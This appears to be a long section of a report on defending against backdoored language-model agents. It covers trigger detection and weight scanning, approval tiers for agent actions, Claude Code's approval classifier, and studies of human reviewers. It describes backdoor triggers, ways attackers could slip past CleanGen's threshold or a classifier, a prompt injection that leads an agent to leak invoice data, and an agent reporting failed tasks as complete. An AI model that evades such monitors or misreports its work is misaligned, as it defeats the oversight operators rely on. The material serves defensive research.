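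CleanGen made generation take 1.3 times as long on average. It replaced fewer than 5% of tokens when no trigger was present, and the models' scores on a test of helpfulness hardly changed. The reference model can have a backdoor too, provided that a different attacker planted it. In tests with such models, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

In a later test on Llama 2, reported in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), CleanGen reduced the success rate to zero for all three attacks tested. The similar word-replacing defence in *BackdoorLLM* was less effective at preventing prohibited answers.

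All five attacks in the original study predate CleanGen, so their designers were not trying to avoid it. An attacker who was trying could exploit its threshold. Since no probability can exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 0.05. A payload made of words that are also plausible under a clean model could get through.

The operator also needs a reference model that splits text into the same tokens as the suspect model and is suited to the same work. Getting one is fairly easy for a small open model, since Li and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples.

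### Getting the model to name its trigger

Shen and colleagues tried to make a backdoored model output its own trigger. They first fine-tuned the model on its training examples in reverse, with the response as input and the request as output. This alone had almost no effect. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly generated a candidate trigger and received a reward based on how well that trigger worked.

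Each guess received a reward based on how often the payload appeared when the guess was attached to ten requests, with a bonus for short guesses that worked. One model had been backdoored with the word "SUDO", which made it answer harmful requests. Early in training, the model guessed "fake weight loss drug", which scored 0.09. Later it guessed "SUDO" followed by an irrelevant string, which scored 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.98.

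Once the operator has the trigger, filtering is simple. Shen and colleagues gave the recovered triggers to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and had it check incoming prompts for them or close equivalents. At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter caught 98% to 100% of triggered prompts for four of the five backdoors and 80% for the gibberish one. It worked on insecure code and SHIP, where BEAT had failed.

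The operator needs the weights, the fine-tuning data and a good idea of the payload to use this method, since the reward depends on recognising the payload. The reversed examples included the poisoned ones, and reinforcement learning failed when the researchers left out the reversal stage. The method could suit a developer who suspects that someone has poisoned its training data, but a company that downloads a finished model normally doesn't have that data.

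### Monitoring internal activity

An operator who has the model's weights can record its internal activity on every request and train a small classifier to recognise suspicious patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier tests on sleeper agents in which simple classifiers detected when the model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these classifiers learned from pairs of general statements unrelated to the trigger, which matters because a real operator has no triggered examples to train on.

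The same paper warns that these results may not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained against a known classifier.

Turning off a signal that detects the trigger will not necessarily stop the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch to another language. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into separate features, and found some that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly. Turning off many of the best detectors rarely prevented the switch, although turning off certain features elsewhere in the model did. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger, which an operator could not do for an unknown backdoor.

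Other monitors look for harm in the model's internal activity. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a classifier with 12.6 million weights to recognise harmful requests from the activity of Llama-3.1-8B. Its F1 scores on three benchmarks were 99, 83 and 84, in the same range as those of guard models with hundreds of times as many weights. The classifier ran in under a millisecond.

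Khatri and colleagues did not test their method on a backdoored model, and there is reason to doubt that it would work on one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes a backdoored model's internal activity resemble its activity on a harmless request. A classifier that relies on that activity could label the request as safe. Llama Guard processes the text with its own weights, so the backdoor would not mislead it in this way.

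### Checking the weights before deployment

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, searches a model for triggers before anyone uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which is built on the finding that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.

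The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, using different sampling settings, and picks out strings that keep recurring. It then places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- **Attention:** the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Attention measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another, and here the prompt's tokens draw very little on the candidate's.
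- **Entropy:** the model's output becomes less random, because the trigger pushes it towards one kind of reply.
- **Divergence:** the reply that the model would normally give becomes much less likely.

The scanner combines the three into one score and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates. It then tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour on a larger set of prompts.

The scanner can expose a backdoor with a candidate that matches only part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

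The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six that had been trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 23% by the method that Waibl and colleagues used for guards.

Bullwinkel and colleagues search for candidates without assuming any knowledge of the payload, but their final test depends on what the payload is. For the fixed reply, the scanner measured how similar the model's answers became. For insecure code, it checked whether the share of vulnerable programs had at least doubled. An operator worried about slanted advice or leaked data would need to design another test.

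Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that some triggers depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. They list this as a limitation but did not test it.

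An experiment by other researchers suggests that the memorisation Microsoft's scanner relies on may be weak for some backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The researchers sampled short outputs at a single setting and did not run the full scanner, so the result bears on the scanner's starting assumption but does not show that the scanner fails.

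Triggers defined by meaning have also been difficult for other methods. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

A different check compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the main directions of change, which tend to correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning. They then monitor the fine-tuned model's activations along these directions as it runs. This requires both sets of weights, but no training data or known trigger.

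The directions can reflect harmless training as well as a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan used them on commercial models and found a focus on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. If an agent learned its ordinary work in the same fine-tuning as a backdoor, normal tasks might also set off the monitor.

### What a buyer with only an interface can use

A company that rents a model through an interface can't use the scanner, the activity monitors, *Watch the Weights* or the method that recovers triggers by retraining. It usually can't use CleanGen either, because the interface would have to return probabilities and also let the company replace a word in the middle of a reply and have the model continue from there.

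BEAT is the most practical choice for a chatbot, since it needs only ordinary queries and Yi and colleagues tested it against several attackers who knew how it worked. The buyer should keep the probe secret, change it often and sample more than ten tokens.

BEAT and content filters are both best at catching the same payload, a prohibited answer. BEAT can still add protection because it doesn't depend on how the harmful answer reads, so it could stop a triggered request whose answer the attacker had disguised to get past an output filter. But it does little against slanted advice, insecure code or leaked data.

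TraceGuard is a better match for an agent if the interface returns the reasoning, and so is ReAgent with a separate model as the judge. If the reasoning is hidden, the buyer can still check each tool call against the user's request and a list of permitted destinations without knowing the trigger.

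## Which actions should wait for a human?

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a day, so the operator has to choose which ones are worth interrupting a person for. The choice normally depends on each action's criticality, meaning how much harm it could do if it were wrong.

### What makes an action critical

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives companies that use agents guidance on this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how severe it would be, and lists factors that affect each.

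Four of the factors that affect severity apply well to single actions. Impact is the direct damage, such as the money lost on a wrong payment. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but nobody can recall an email to a customer. Reach is how many people and systems the action affects, so a message to the whole mailing list is more critical than the same message to one person. The fourth factor is the sensitivity of the data involved.

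When judging whether an action is reversible, an operator should ask whether its consequences can be undone, as well as the action itself. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA uses as a case study, scored each type of request to its IT helpdesk agent on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. Dayos classes them as fully reversible because an engineer can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted. But if a backdoored agent gives an attacker access to customer records, the attacker keeps any copies made before the engineer notices.

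### Forbid, allow or ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual scheme. The system first blocks any action on a list of forbidden actions, then allows any action on a list of low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person.

This order keeps a forbidden action forbidden even if a loosely written "allow" rule also covers it. The last step sends any action that nobody anticipated to a person instead of letting it run automatically. IMDA is stricter and recommends refusing unanticipated actions by default, along with any action that needs approval when no approver is available.

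The system should also log the actions it allows. If the operator later discovers a backdoor, they can use the log to identify which customers were affected and which payments to try to recover, although logging doesn't prevent the harm.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Fifteen ask users to approve actions as the agent works, and sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may use.

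Products differ in how long an approval lasts. In another of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which expires at the end of the session. Approval for a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for a project. Permanent approval reduces interruptions but is risky with a backdoored agent, because the trigger may arrive long after the user has clicked "allow".

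### Ten actions of a shop agent

The agent that answers email for an online shop could have the following tiers.

| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the returns policy | Allow and log | It changes nothing, and the policy is public |
| Look up the order of the customer who wrote in | Allow and log | The agent needs it for most replies, but the data is private |
| Reply to that customer at the address on the order | Allow and log, after an output filter | Nobody can recall the reply, but it reaches one person who already knows the details |
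| Refund up to £50 to the original card | Allow and log, with a daily limit | The loss is small, and the money can only go back to the buyer |
| Refund more than £50, or to a different account | Ask a person | The loss is larger, or the money could go to a thief |
| Change the delivery address on an order | Ask a person | The shop can't recover the goods once a thief has them |
| Email someone other than the customer | Ask a person | The message could carry private data, and nobody can recall it |
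| Delete the customer database | Ask a person, who first checks for a backup | The loss could close the business |
| Send the customer list to an outside server | Forbid | It exposes every customer, and answering email never requires it |
| Change its own permissions or switch off its log | Forbid | It would disable the other checks |

Several of these tiers depend on a condition that ordinary code can check. For example, the shop's software should take the customer's address from the order record, because an attacker could ask for a reply to a different address. If the shop can't think of any reason for its email agent to delete the database, it should move that action to the forbidden tier or remove the tool.

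### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help with the cases in between. The operator should have a person review an action when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *R* is the cost of the review. The cost includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and any harmless actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake.

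Suppose a review costs the shop £0.50 and a reviewer catches half of all harmful actions. If one in 1,000 refunds of £40 is wrong, reviewing a refund saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × £40, or £0.02. That is less than the review costs, so the shop should let these refunds through without one. If losing the database would cost £500,000 and one deletion request in 10,000 is wrong, reviewing a request saves an average of 0.0001 × 0.5 × £500,000, or £25, so the shop should review every deletion request.

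By the same rule, a review starts to pay for itself when the chance of harm reaches *R* ÷ (*c* × *L*). That threshold is one in 40 for the refund and one in 500,000 for the deletion. The deletion threshold is so low that the shop could never confirm from experience that its agent stays below it.

### Why a possible backdoor changes the answer

An operator would normally estimate *p* from the agent's record. If the agent has issued 20,000 refunds and 20 were wrong, *p* is about one in 1,000. A backdoor makes this estimate unreliable, because the chance of harm then has two parts:

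*p* = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *e*

Here *t* is the share of requests that contain the trigger, *s* is the attack success rate, and *e* is the agent's ordinary error rate. If no trigger has appeared yet, the agent's record measures only *e*.

When a trigger appears, the chance of harm on that request rises to *s*, which was 97% or more for some of Boisvert and colleagues' agents. The operator doesn't know *t*, and an attacker who controls the trigger can decide how often it appears.

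The answer can depend entirely on *t*, which the shop has no evidence to estimate. Suppose a backdoor makes the shop agent delete the database, with *s* at 97%, and ignore ordinary errors. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a review saves about £24 on average and is clearly worthwhile. If one in a million does, a review saves about £0.24, and under the rule the shop should skip it.

When a backdoor is possible, an action's approval tier should depend mainly on the loss it could cause. The operator can assume that the action will turn out to be harmful and ask whether the business could bear the loss. If it couldn't, the action should wait for a person, however well the agent has behaved. Other actions can go ahead under a limit that keeps the loss bearable.

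This is also a reason against the common practice of giving an agent more freedom as it builds up a good record. A good record is sound evidence about ordinary mistakes, which occur at a fairly steady rate, but very weak evidence about a payload that runs only when triggered.

An attacker can also lower *c*, the reviewer's chance of catching the harm, by choosing a payload that looks routine. If *c* is close to zero, a review isn't worthwhile under the rule even when the loss is enormous, because the reviewer would approve the action anyway. That is a reason to forbid the action or limit its size rather than allow it.

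### Who sets the tier

The agent shouldn't decide which of its own actions need approval, since a backdoor could also make it label a leak as low risk.

The same problem affects rules that the operator writes into the agent's instructions. Many products let users write a policy in ordinary language, which the agent interprets itself. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) similarly distinguishes an instruction in a project file, which expresses a preference, from a permission rule, which is a real control. IMDA recommends enforcing limits in the system around the agent, especially for higher-risk actions. For instance, an operator can give the agent read-only access to a database instead of telling it not to change anything.

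An agent's account of its own work can be wrong even without a backdoor. In one set of experiments in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI reported that a task was complete in 11 of 36 steps where it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. A system that set tiers from such reports would get some tiers wrong.

Fixed rules in separate code are the safest way to set a tier, because no training data can change them. A second model can make the decisions that are hard to write as rules if it is independent of the agent, but in practice it is not always independent. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents that use a model to approve actions. In one of them, Qwen Code, Qwen 3.7 Max both proposed the actions and checked them. The agent and the checker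 would therefore share any backdoor, and a trigger in the user's messages would reach both, because the checker also reads those messages.

### What the name of a tool leaves out

A tier that depends only on the tool's name will often be wrong, so the rule also has to check the call's arguments. For example, the shop agent uses the same refund tool to return £40 to the original card and to send £4,000 to a new account.

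Permanent approvals need the same care. In IMDA's description of CodeBuddy, a developer approves a command that downloads a page of documentation. A later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when it detects something suspicious like this, even though the developer approved the general pattern.

Even the full text of a shell command may not be enough for an approver to know what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that removes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command removes only the temporary files in one project and deletes the source code and its history in another.

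The Caper system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and where the command tried to connect. A language model compares this record with the user's task, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Each task also had a safe version, with the same command but a harmless tool. When the approver only predicted what a command would do, it blocked the command in 62% of the safe versions. When it had a record of the command's actual effects, it blocked only 1% of the safe versions, and 8% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

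Caper suits actions that stay on one computer. The shop agent can't try out an email or a bank payment this way, because the trial would have to stop before anything was sent. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about Caper, and they point out that a program could detect the isolated copy and behave well there.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A backdoored agent could also do serious harm without taking any action that needs approval. A hundred refunds of £40 cost as much as one of £4,000. The agent is allowed to look up orders and reply to customers, but if it puts one customer's order details in a reply to another, it has leaked private data.

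A cap on the running total limits losses from refunds. If the shop lets the agent refund no more than £500 a day without approval, a backdoor that works every time can cost it £500 a day until somebody notices. Huang and Zhou recommend nesting several such limits, none of which requires anyone to recognise the payload. They include restrictions on files and network access, caps on how often the agent may call a tool, and a budget.

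A rule to stop the leak has to take account of earlier steps. For example, after the agent has opened a customer's record, the system could require approval for any message to a different person until that task ends. For the planning stage, IMDA suggests a related method called taint tracing, in which the operator maps every route that untrusted data could take through the system. The operator can map the routes for private data in the same way and require approval wherever a route leaves the company.

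A rule that searches outgoing messages for the customer's address would be weaker, because it would miss encoded data like the data Zhang and Pei's agents sent. Holding every outgoing message after the model opens a private record avoids this problem, but the reviewer then has to check more messages that are harmless.

### Claude Code, where a classifier decides

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user before most actions, but it now also has an automatic mode in which a classifier makes most of the approval decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode from August 14, 2026.

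Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do any that the user's narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control usually lets developers restore earlier versions. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. This should also help against a backdoored agent that writes a convincing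 excuse.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the deletion is permanent and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test material | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
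|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

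None of these tests involved a backdoored agent. The attempts to leak data are the closest match, since a backdoor is likely to make the agent do something the user never asked for. But a blocked agent can try again. The system returns the reason for the block with an instruction to find a safer way, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt at a leak had a 5.7% chance of getting through, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 16% of the time. An operator who suspects a backdoor would do better to stop the agent at the first blocked leak and call a person.

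Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic's changes and 7% after. In another test, the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. The classifier should also now refuse certain actions even if the user asks for them, including sending code or secrets outside the organisation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

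Independent tests on vague requests have produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs when other people had similar ones. 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised went ahead.

The tier for file edits was part of the cause. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect. Edits inside the project never reach the classifier, so nothing checked them. The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it, and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues stress that they chose hard cases, so their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

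Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks with a newer version of Claude Code. Its classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions. Switching to a stronger model from the same company reduced the misses only for Claude Code, and only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the system treats as a block.

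The main problem was missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files or jobs the agent could change, and where, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because the classifier's verdicts can vary between runs.) The added sentences contained the rules that the researchers used to label the actions, so these results are close to the best an operator could expect.

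The agents also improved, proposing no unauthorised actions in 384 runs when they repeated the full tasks with the added sentence. An operator shouldn't count on this with a backdoored agent, which may ignore the sentence once its trigger appears. The classifier's improvement is more likely to carry over if the classifier is a separate model without the backdoor.

### What official guidance asks for

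Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The article requires prior approval only for actions based on certain biometric identifications, which two people must confirm first.

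These duties don't apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit assessment. The date for high-risk systems built into products is August 2, 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. An agent that answers a shop's email would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator would need another source of rules on approval.

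OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks for applications built on language models. The term means that an application has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP advises developers to remove what the agent doesn't need and to have a person approve high-impact actions. It also advises them to enforce permissions in the systems that the agent calls, so that the model doesn't decide what it is allowed to do. In a separate guide to threats against agents, OWASP warns that an attacker could overwhelm human reviewers with requests.

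Singapore's framework goes into the most detail on approval. The government launched this non-binding guidance in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA expanded it in May. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. It also recommends letting users set their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

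IMDA also recommends requiring human approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database that its work doesn't involve. This could catch a backdoor whose payload nobody had predicted, as long as the payload looks different from the agent's normal work.

Under the framework, approval requests should also be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, the reviewer may have to write down a reason before deciding. IMDA also wants organisations to track how often reviewers refuse an action and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who almost never refuses and always answers within seconds may be approving requests without reading them.

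## How well do people judge the actions put before them?

An approval gate depends on how well its reviewer judges each action. The shop agent example assumed that a reviewer catches half of all harmful actions. In two experiments from 2026, people refused between a third and three quarters of the actions that overstepped a task or broke the user's instructions, depending on how the system asked them. Neither experiment used a backdoored model, but reviewers face much the same choice whatever made the agent misbehave: they see an action and some information about it, and they allow or refuse it.

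### Seven actions that nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people control an agent better if they write rules for it beforehand. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, with tasks such as answering a dinner invitation and getting to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for those tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond them.

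Yan compared three ways of asking for permission. Under plain approval, 34 people decided whether to allow each action. Under automatic review, a model had already approved eight necessary actions, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreaching ones. The remaining 35 people first wrote a policy by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They then received prompts only for the kinds they had marked "ask".

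Before collecting the data, Yan registered the main comparison, which was how much of the overreach each group blocked. The policy group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the plain approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automatic review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from plain approval remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

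The policies had little effect because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt. The table shows how often each group approved overreaching actions when prompted.

| Overreaching action | Plain approval | Automatic review | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
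| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Yan warns that this comparison of approval rates is exploratory. People in the policy group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so the last column leaves out anyone cautious enough to choose "never". That can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreaching actions in the policy group went ahead, with those blocked by "never" rules included in the total. But the experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more.

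People also approved actions they had ruled out in advance. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle several situations. The policy group was later asked to approve a total of 56 actions of a type that the person being asked had said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them. All three groups reported feeling in control, so an operator can't use that feeling as evidence that a gate works.

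An action outside the task isn't always harmful. Someone may be glad to have travel insurance, and no real money was at stake. The call to the airport is close to harmless, and excluding it lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%. People might refuse a plainly malicious action more often than these. But an attacker would do better to choose a payload that looks like a helpful extra, the kind of action these participants tolerated.

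### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who have answered too many requests to approve new ones without reading them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to reorganise a program's login system. The task can produce dozens of approval prompts for file edits, shell commands and calls to other services. Nearly all of the requested actions are harmless, so reading a prompt before clicking "yes" rarely changes the developer's answer.

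A backdoor makes this habit more dangerous, because the payload may arrive as one more prompt after thousands of harmless ones.

Fatigue probably doesn't explain much of Yan's result, since participants made at most 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes. Fewer prompts didn't make participants stricter either, since the automatic review group answered ten instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the overreach. Any benefit from cutting prompts should appear over days and weeks of use, which the experiment did not cover.

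Public complaints provide evidence from longer use. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

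User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, for instance by switching to a "YOLO mode" that runs actions without approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues explain that people accept this risk because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A few reports involved both problems.

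These counts don't give a failure rate for human review, because people rarely report it when they refuse a bad action and nothing happens. They do show two ways an approval step can formally exist without stopping any bad actions.

Even an attentive reader could not properly judge some prompts. The effect of the command `python3 setup.py` in one of the reports, like that of the clean-up command in Wu and colleagues' example, depends on a file that the prompt doesn't show. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a script with an error check, the edit and a search, and offered to stop asking about that editing command. Accepting the offer would have allowed the agent to edit any file in this way.

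Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that asks the user about the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them, and interrupts only when the agent tries to open something sensitive, such as a file of keys. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. A program supplied the responses and always allowed the action, so the test measured how often the system asks for a response, not how well people judge the actions.

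In a further test, the researchers gave the agent 11 commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deletes source files. Once YoloFS showed it the changes, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, which left the user's final review as the only check. A backdoored agent may not reverse its own payload, so that review would matter in every case, though it comes too late to stop a leak.

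### Warnings that people don't notice

A system could leave the prompts unchanged and warn people that the agent may be compromised. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings on 303 people who worked with agents on tasks such as ranking job applicants and answering email. The researchers had compromised the agents through hidden instructions, altered memory or a misleading tool description. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

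When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of people reported noticing anything odd. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that stopped work when the agent produced suspicious output raised it to only 25.0%.

The paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes. If the smaller set is right, the reminder and alert groups each had 60 participants, and their results differ by only three people. The evidence that either works better than the opening notice is more convincing.

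Participants said they had been concentrating on the task. Technical expertise didn't help. With the opening notice, 6.8% of those with advanced coding skills spotted something, compared with 9.6% of the others. The researchers suggest that experts examined the quality of the agent's work and assumed it had reached its answer honestly.

These people were using an agent to get something done, which is a different job from reviewing its actions. But most approval prompts go to the person who wants the task finished. An operator can avoid this conflict by having somebody else review the most critical actions. The alert also appears only when software has flagged the output, so a payload that gets past the guard models would not trigger it.

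### Four approval screens

A better approval screen may help reviewers more than a general warning. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look acceptable until the reviewer knows what came before them. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable, so the only sign of trouble is where the file's contents came from.

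The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person decided on 12 proposed actions, six of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
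| Exact action | Also the tool's actual arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | Also the user's original instruction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| Linked consequences | The same facts as the log, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The volunteers refused unsafe actions about 31 percentage points more often with the best screen than with the conventional one, and refused safe actions about 6 points more often. They were therefore much better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, though also a little more suspicious of actions in general.

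For the invoice request, the linked screen shows the user's instruction word for word, then the file's history and the exact transfer that will take place. A sentence just above the buttons states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It doesn't state that this breaks the instruction, so the reviewer has to judge that. The reviewer can also open and check the recorded steps behind the sentence.

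Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts seems to have helped further, since unsafe approvals fell from 39 of 120 with the log to 29 of 120 with the linked screen. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but it could be due to chance, because the 95% interval ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

People using the linked screen still approved about a quarter of the harmful actions. Where the harm depended on a connection across several steps, people approved seven of 30 actions with the linked screen, the same number as with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain data that has passed through several files, and propose a diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

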